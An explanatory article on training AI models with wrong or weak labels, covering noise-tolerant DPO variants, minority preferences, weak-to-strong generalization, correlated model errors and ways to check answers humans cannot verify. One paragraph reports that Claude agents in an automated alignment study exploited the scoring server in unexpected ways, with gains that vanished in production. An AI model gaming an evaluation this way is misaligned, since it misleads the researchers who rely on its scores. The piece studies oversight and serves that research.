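The new weights raised Bob's agreement with Alice by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. The two comparison methods based on distance made Bob's labels worse. The procedure counted half of the pairs as harmful, although only about 27% of Bob's labels differed from Alice's, so it corrected a general tendency without identifying which labels were wrong. The simulation also assumes that Bob and Alice see the same correctness score. A real non-expert may miss a factual error, and new weights wouldn't help with that.

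### Training methods that tolerate wrong preferences

Much recent work leaves the labels in place and changes the training. It often builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss, but an answer's reward is

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the chatbot being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier version and $\beta$ sets the scale. The margin is again the difference between the two rewards.

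*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces a method called GAPO. For each batch, GAPO shifts the chatbot's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin, then gives less weight to pairs whose margins drop sharply. The researchers compared GAPO with DPO and Dr.DPO, an earlier method for noisy labels, on Anthropic-HH. They reversed labels either at random or according to length, so that shorter answers appeared better. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each model preferred the chosen answer.

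| Labels reversed | DPO, random | Dr.DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Reversing 10% of the labels by length hurt DPO more than reversing 40% at random. Dr.DPO's accuracy fell below 50% once 20% of the labels were reversed by length. Dr.DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model fits poorly, and once the model favors short answers, these include pairs correctly labeled as favoring the longer answer. With 40% of the labels reversed by length, its accuracy was close to 43%, which is what a model would get by always choosing the shorter answer if the test pairs resemble Min and colleagues' validation set.

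GAPO lowers the weight of wrong labels but does not reliably identify them. In a test with 20% of labels randomly reversed, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were reversed, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. About 70% of the lowest-weighted pairs had their original labels.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further and partly reverses suspect labels. It subtracts the recent average from each margin and divides the result by the recent standard deviation to get $z$. A softmax then splits the pair's weight among keeping the label, reversing it, and treating the pair as a tie. With equal starting weights and all temperatures set to 1, the scores for these three options are $z$, $-z$ and $-|z|$. For a pair with $z = -2$, 96% of the weight goes to reversing the label.

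Because $z$ measures a margin relative to the average, the method can reverse a label that the chatbot agrees with. If the average margin is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a pair with a margin of +0.2 has a $z$ of −1.6 and gets a "reverse" weight of 0.92. When the researchers reversed 20% of the labels at random, the average "reverse" weight was 0.473 for those labels and 0.197 for the rest. There were four times as many labels in the second group, so they received more than 60% of the total "reverse" weight, though some of them may have been wrong from the start.

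The AUC for finding the reversed labels was 0.731, but partial reversal still helped training. Across 57 comparisons, PLC-DPO's answers beat those of ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. Most of these verdicts came from a reward model, which could have its own biases. The experiments with reversed labels didn't include reversals by length. Cho, Ahn and Yun also acknowledge that the margin may be misleading when the chatbot and its frozen earlier version share systematic errors.

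SelectiveRM, by Pan, Yang and colleagues, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar answers and leaves the worst matches out of training. It works best when the share left out is close to the error rate, which the overseer has to estimate. On HelpSteer with artificially reversed labels, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. The researchers acknowledge that it may struggle when errors follow a pattern that looks correct.

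ABC-Align compares an AI judge's labels with human labels on a small set of examples and uses the average difference to correct training on a much larger set. This can offset the judge's general preference for longer responses without identifying any individual wrong label. But if the people who labeled the small set share that preference, the average difference won't reflect it, so the method can't correct it.

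| Method | Treatment of a suspect label | Does it identify wrong labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on a chosen validation set | Lists it for review | It ranks them, but people must check |
| Dr.DPO and GAPO | Reduces its weight | No |
| PLC-DPO | Partly reverses or neutralizes it | Only roughly |
| SelectiveRM | Leaves it out of training | It selects suspects but doesn't verify them |
| ABC-Align | Corrects the average error | No |

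### What happens to minority preferences

Reducing the weight of poorly fitted labels can also make a model ignore a minority's preferences. In the 60/40 split between direct and careful answers, suppose a method weights each label by the probability that the model currently gives it. The first fit gives directness a probability of 60%, so the majority's labels get a weight of 0.6 and the minority's get 0.4. The next fit then gives directness $0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) \approx 69\%$. Each further fit multiplies the odds by 1.5, and after nine reweighted fits the probability is 98%, even though the labels are still split 60/40.

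Ordinary training already favors the majority. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that a single reward model underserves minority groups even when their preferences are consistent, because a group's influence depends on how often it appears in the data. It proposes learning separate rewards for different kinds of preference. SelectiveRM could make the problem worse, since a minority's labels are likely to contradict the other labels on similar answers. PLC-DPO's tie option is meant for unclear pairs, but its average "tie" weight hardly changed with human disagreement. In a dataset with several annotators per pair, the weight was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous and 0.090 when they were divided.

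Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many of the annotators' responses don't express a real preference, so keeping every label isn't neutral either.

Whether a minority label can be wrong depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, annotators who supply evidence the designers lack, and annotators who have some authority of their own as representatives of the public. In the first two cases, a label can be an error if it departs from the designers' standard or from the facts. In the third, a label is closer to a vote, and reducing its weight gives the annotator less say.

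An overseer who records which annotator gave each label can check whether the negative margins come from the same people. If some annotators consistently choose careful answers, random error probably isn't the cause. But a habit of choosing long answers would be just as consistent, so the overseer also needs to ask these annotators for their reasons. An annotator who wanted the extra detail has expressed a preference, but one who assumed longer answers are more accurate may have made a mistake that a fact-check can reveal.

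## When the supervisor knows less than the model

A fact-check can settle a dispute over a label only if someone can do it. As models improve, they will write code and arguments that their supervisors can't fully evaluate, and the supervisors' labels will be wrong on questions that the model could have answered. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studied this situation using small models in place of human supervisors. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model.

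### Training on weak labels and scoring against the truth

The usual experiment has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on half of a dataset with correct labels.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.
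5. Score all three on test examples with correct labels, which the student never trains on.

The accuracy from step 4 is called the ceiling. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In one case, the supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was 56.6% accurate on ImageNet. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO ViT-B/8, a network that had learned from images without any labels. The student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, a PGR of about 42%. A student using a smaller DINO network had a higher PGR, 58%, but reached only 60.7% accuracy, because it reached only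 63.7% even with correct labels.

On language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

### How students come to repeat supervisor errors

Burns and colleagues found that students gradually learn their supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it can't have been memorizing individual labels and must have been learning a pattern in the errors that carried over to new examples.

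Larger student models repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they have more capacity to fit those errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

An overseer can put a lower limit on this imitation without knowing which labels are wrong. Suppose the supervisor is right 80% of the time and the student agrees with it 88% of the time. The two can agree on a correct answer in at most 80% of cases, so they share a wrong answer in at least 8%. The student therefore repeats at least two fifths of the supervisor's errors. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

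### Errors a student can imitate and errors it cannot

To test how much the kind of error matters, Burns and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's answers. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. When they instead trained the student on correct labels flipped at random, at the same error rate, it became much more accurate than its labels. When the labels contained both kinds of error, the student corrected most of the random errors but kept the supervisor's pattern of errors.

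A more extreme test included the supervisor's answer in each question, and the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Future models may also easily imitate human supervisors, because training on human text may make them very good at predicting what people will say.

When the supervisor makes errors the model can imitate, an overseer also has fewer disagreements to investigate. The table uses invented numbers for a supervisor that gets 2,000 of 10,000 two-choice questions wrong.

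| | Random errors | Imitable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor errors the student corrects | 1,900 | 200 |
| Supervisor errors the student repeats | 100 | 1,800 |
| Correct labels the student contradicts | 400 | 160 |
| Total disagreements | 2,300 | 360 |
| Disagreements in which the supervisor is wrong | 83% | 56% |

A search that starts from disagreements misses nine tenths of the errors in the right-hand column. The repeated errors would also have positive margins and look like well-learned examples, as wrong preference labels do when the reward model shares the annotators' habits.

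### Early correction and overtraining

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes mathematically how a student can correct its supervisor. Each example in the paper's model contains two features related to the label, plus noise. In the simulation, 40% of the examples had only easy features, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had one of each. The supervisor is a linear network, which can't learn the hard features because each one appears with both positive and negative signs in the same class and the effects cancel. It therefore guesses on the examples with only hard features and should get half of them right, for an expected accuracy of 70% + 15% = 85%. Its measured accuracy was 85.1%.

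The student, a nonlinear network, can learn the hard features from examples that contain both easy and hard features. The supervisor labels these examples correctly because of the easy feature. Hard features appear in 60% of the examples, and only 15% of all examples are mislabeled, so three quarters of the examples with a hard feature have correct labels.

The paper proves that, with enough data, the student at some point early in training gives the true answer on every training example, including those the supervisor mislabeled. At that point, its error on new examples is close to zero. In the simulation with 20,000 examples, accuracy came close to 100% and then fell as training continued. The paper doesn't prove this decline, but attributes it to the mislabeled examples coming to dominate the updates, as they do in ordinary training with wrong labels. Here, that undoes what the student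 has learned about the hard features.

Overtraining did not always cancel the gain. A student trained on 2,000 examples until it fitted the labels still finished above its supervisor, but one trained on 75 never did much better than its supervisor. In another experiment, Oh, Song and Yun used pairs of handwritten digits and made some of the digits very dark to serve as hard features. After a fixed 300 epochs, the student was 2.4 points more accurate than its supervisor with 1,000 examples, but only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This fits the theory, but the student's accuracy varied by more than a point between runs.

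### Finding the stopping point without true labels

When a held-out set labeled by the supervisor replaces one with true labels, a student that imitates the supervisor's errors scores better, because the held-out labels contain the same errors. On language tasks, stopping training at the best score on the supervisor's labels gave a PGR about 10 percentage points lower than stopping at the best score on the true labels.

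The theory also suggests stopping training when the student's agreement with the supervisor equals the supervisor's accuracy, which an overseer could estimate from a checked sample. The two are equal at the ideal stopping point because the student there agrees with all of the supervisor's correct labels and none of its wrong ones. But the rule can fail if the student makes errors of its own. For example, if the supervisor is right 80% of the time, a student that repeats half of the supervisor's errors and contradicts an equal number of its correct labels also agrees with it 80% of the time, but is no more accurate than the supervisor.

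Planting random wrong labels, as AUM does, would not help here, because the student can learn the supervisor's pattern of errors long before it memorizes individual labels. A trusted set is more useful if it includes the kinds of questions the supervisor gets wrong. Even then, a small decline in accuracy would be hard to detect, because with 400 checked examples and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 4 points.

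*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) filters the labels instead of looking for a stopping point. It keeps the questions that the supervisor answers consistently, trains the student on them, and then has the student label the discarded questions. Stricter filtering made the kept labels more accurate. But the filter would also keep wrong labels if the supervisor gave them consistently.

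True labels can also affect the result through the choice of method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of the company's researchers spent a week on existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with two small Qwen models. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents could submit attempts to a scoring server, so the true labels guided their search even though the student never trained on them. Anthropic also reports that the agents exploited the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't expected, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

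### Learning when to trust the weak supervisor

In June 2026, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, in *Trust Functions*, proposed predicting which of the supervisor's labels are correct. Their trust function is a small network whose input is the supervisor's internal state, taken from the last layer at the final token of its answer. The method works as follows:

1. Have the supervisor answer questions whose correct answers are known.
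2. Train the trust function to predict from the internal state whether each answer is right.
3. Have the supervisor answer new questions without known answers, and score each answer with the trust function.
4. Train the student only on the answers with the highest scores.

For general knowledge, they trained the trust function on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets. The table shows the student's accuracy with the smallest model of each family as supervisor. The chess puzzles for training and testing came from the same collection.

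| Task and student | Random selection of weak labels | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The paper measures improvement from the untrained student's accuracy, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's. In the first row, the supervisor's accuracy was 43.1% and the untrained student's was 73.8%, so the student would have a PGR of 81% before any training. Random selection recovered 12% of the possible gain over the untrained student, and the trust function recovered 96%.

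In the last row, the student did better with selected weak labels than with the same number of correct ones. The selection seems to matter more than the labels, because replacing the selected moves with the dataset's answers lowered accuracy only to 43.6%. The trust function favored easier puzzles, which is useful for training but leaves unresolved many of the hard cases, where a dispute is most likely.

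The method needs correct answers to questions like the new ones, including some that the supervisor gets wrong. If the known answers came from the same supervisor, the trust function would learn to trust the supervisor's errors. The trust function can transfer to harder questions in the same format, but less reliably. After it was trained on ordinary competition mathematics, only 69% of the answers it selected for harder problems were correct, compared with 98% for general knowledge. It also got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also use a small set of correct answers from the new task to choose a cut-off that limits the share of wrong labels.

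### What a student inherits from its supervisor

An overseer who knows how accurate a supervisor is still can't be sure how good its student will be. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, November 2026) proves this for students that learn linearly, such as a linear classifier on fixed features. Such a student inherits the supervisor's errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two groups of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

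They also show that you can't always tell from unlabeled data whether training on a supervisor helps. Suppose each input has three independent features $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to +1 or −1. The supervisor's answer is always $2u + z + v$. The student can't use $v$, so it learns $2u + z$. The table compares two possibilities for the correct answer.

| | Truth is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ |
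|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Effect of training on these labels | Worse by 1 | Better by 3 |

The inputs, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are the same in both columns, so the student differs from the supervisor by the same amount, $v$. On the left, that difference is correct information that the student has lost, and on the right it is part of an error that the student has filtered out. The overseer could not tell which is the case by analyzing these answers alone.

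A few correct labels can help an overseer choose how much weight to give each of several supervisors. The expected loss from a poor choice shrinks in proportion to the number of correct labels. It grows with the number of supervisors but not with the size of the student. These results assume squared error and a linear student, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data, so they may not carry over to fine-tuned language models.

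### Why agreement between models is weak confirmation

An overseer without correct labels might ask other models and accept the majority answer. This works only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

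Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models using a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models acting as judges also favored models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B was 10 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the test.

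*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. If three forecasters have errors of equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, averaging their forecasts multiplies the error variance by $(1 + 2\rho)/3$. Averaging therefore removes 15% of the variance at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% at 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters according to the paper.

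A majority vote can even be less accurate than one of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one was right.

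Shared errors also limit methods that use agreement to decide which labels to trust. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) rates each label on a step of biological reasoning by how much several automatic judges agree on that step and on similar ones. If all the judges made the same mistake on all of these steps, the wrong labels would get the highest possible rating.

### The case for and against deferring to the stronger model

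When a strong student keeps rejecting a weak supervisor's label, Burns and colleagues see a reason to side with the student. Pretraining may already have taught it the task, in which case the weak labels only need to indicate which task to perform. Their confidence loss builds on this idea by mixing the supervisor's answer with the student's own. For a question with two possible answers, the training target is

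$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x)$$

where $f_w$ is the probability the supervisor gives to "true", and $\hat{f}$ is 1 if the student leans toward "true" and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and the student leans toward "false", the target falls from 0.9 to 0.225, so the student ends up training mostly on its own answer.

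With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the harm from stopping at the wrong time. On a few datasets it didn't help or made the student worse.

Deferring to the student is risky because the same loss would reinforce a rule nobody intended. A network that relies on the grass also rejects the label "camel" persistently and confidently, and training it on its own answer would entrench the shortcut. The student may also have succeeded in these experiments partly because the tasks were familiar, since Burns and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining data probably included similar questions. A strong model may not be familiar with tasks that people can't do.

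*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies a related approach in which the strong model sees the weak labels and writes better ones. In the paper's mathematical setting, the strong model has to infer from flawed labels which of several tasks the supervisor meant. It generally still assigns some probability to the wrong tasks, so the new labels contain errors that more data can't remove. Training directly on the weak labels has a similar limit.

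Goel and colleagues compared weak supervisors with strong models trained on correct labels. A student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time when the supervisor was wrong and the strong model right, but only 42.2% of the time when the supervisor was right and the strong model wrong. Always deferring to the student would therefore correct many of the supervisor's errors, but it would also replace the supervisor's right answer with a wrong one in most of the second group of cases.

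### Checking answers that no human can verify

Burns and colleagues suggest testing whether a model's answers are consistent, for example across different wordings of a question. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It can reveal that a model is wrong somewhere, but it can't show that the model is right, because a model that always reports what a typical person would say can be as consistent as that person's beliefs.

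An overseer could also test the model on easier questions that people can answer, but success there may not extend to harder ones. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on somewhat harder puzzles but did no better on the hardest ones than without fine-tuning.

A better check is to compare the answer with an observable outcome that depends on neither the supervisor nor the model, such as whether code runs correctly or a forecast event happens. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the engine Stockfish to evaluate moves that the trust function had rated highly but the dataset had marked as wrong. Stockfish often rated these moves above the dataset's own answer, so in those cases the label was wrong.

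Even if checks showed that a model was right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor, that would not prove it had learned the intended rule. Suppose nobody could tell cows from camels by sight, but a DNA test could. Of 10,000 photographs, 100 show an animal on a background unusual for its species, and the supervisor mislabels 20% of all photographs at random. A network that looks only at the background would disagree with the supervisor on 1,980 mislabeled photographs with ordinary backgrounds and 80 correctly labeled photographs with unusual ones. DNA tests would show that the network was right in 96% of these disagreements, even though it is wrong about every animal on an unusual background.

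The overseer therefore has to look at which disputes the network gets wrong. A random sample of 100 would include only about four exceptions, so it is better to test more photographs of the kinds on which a suspected shortcut would fail. A network that recognizes the animals should be right in most of those disputes too, while one that uses the background would be wrong in all of them. If the overseer doesn't suspect a particular shortcut, the disputes the network got wrong are the best place to look for one, because they may share the feature that misled it.
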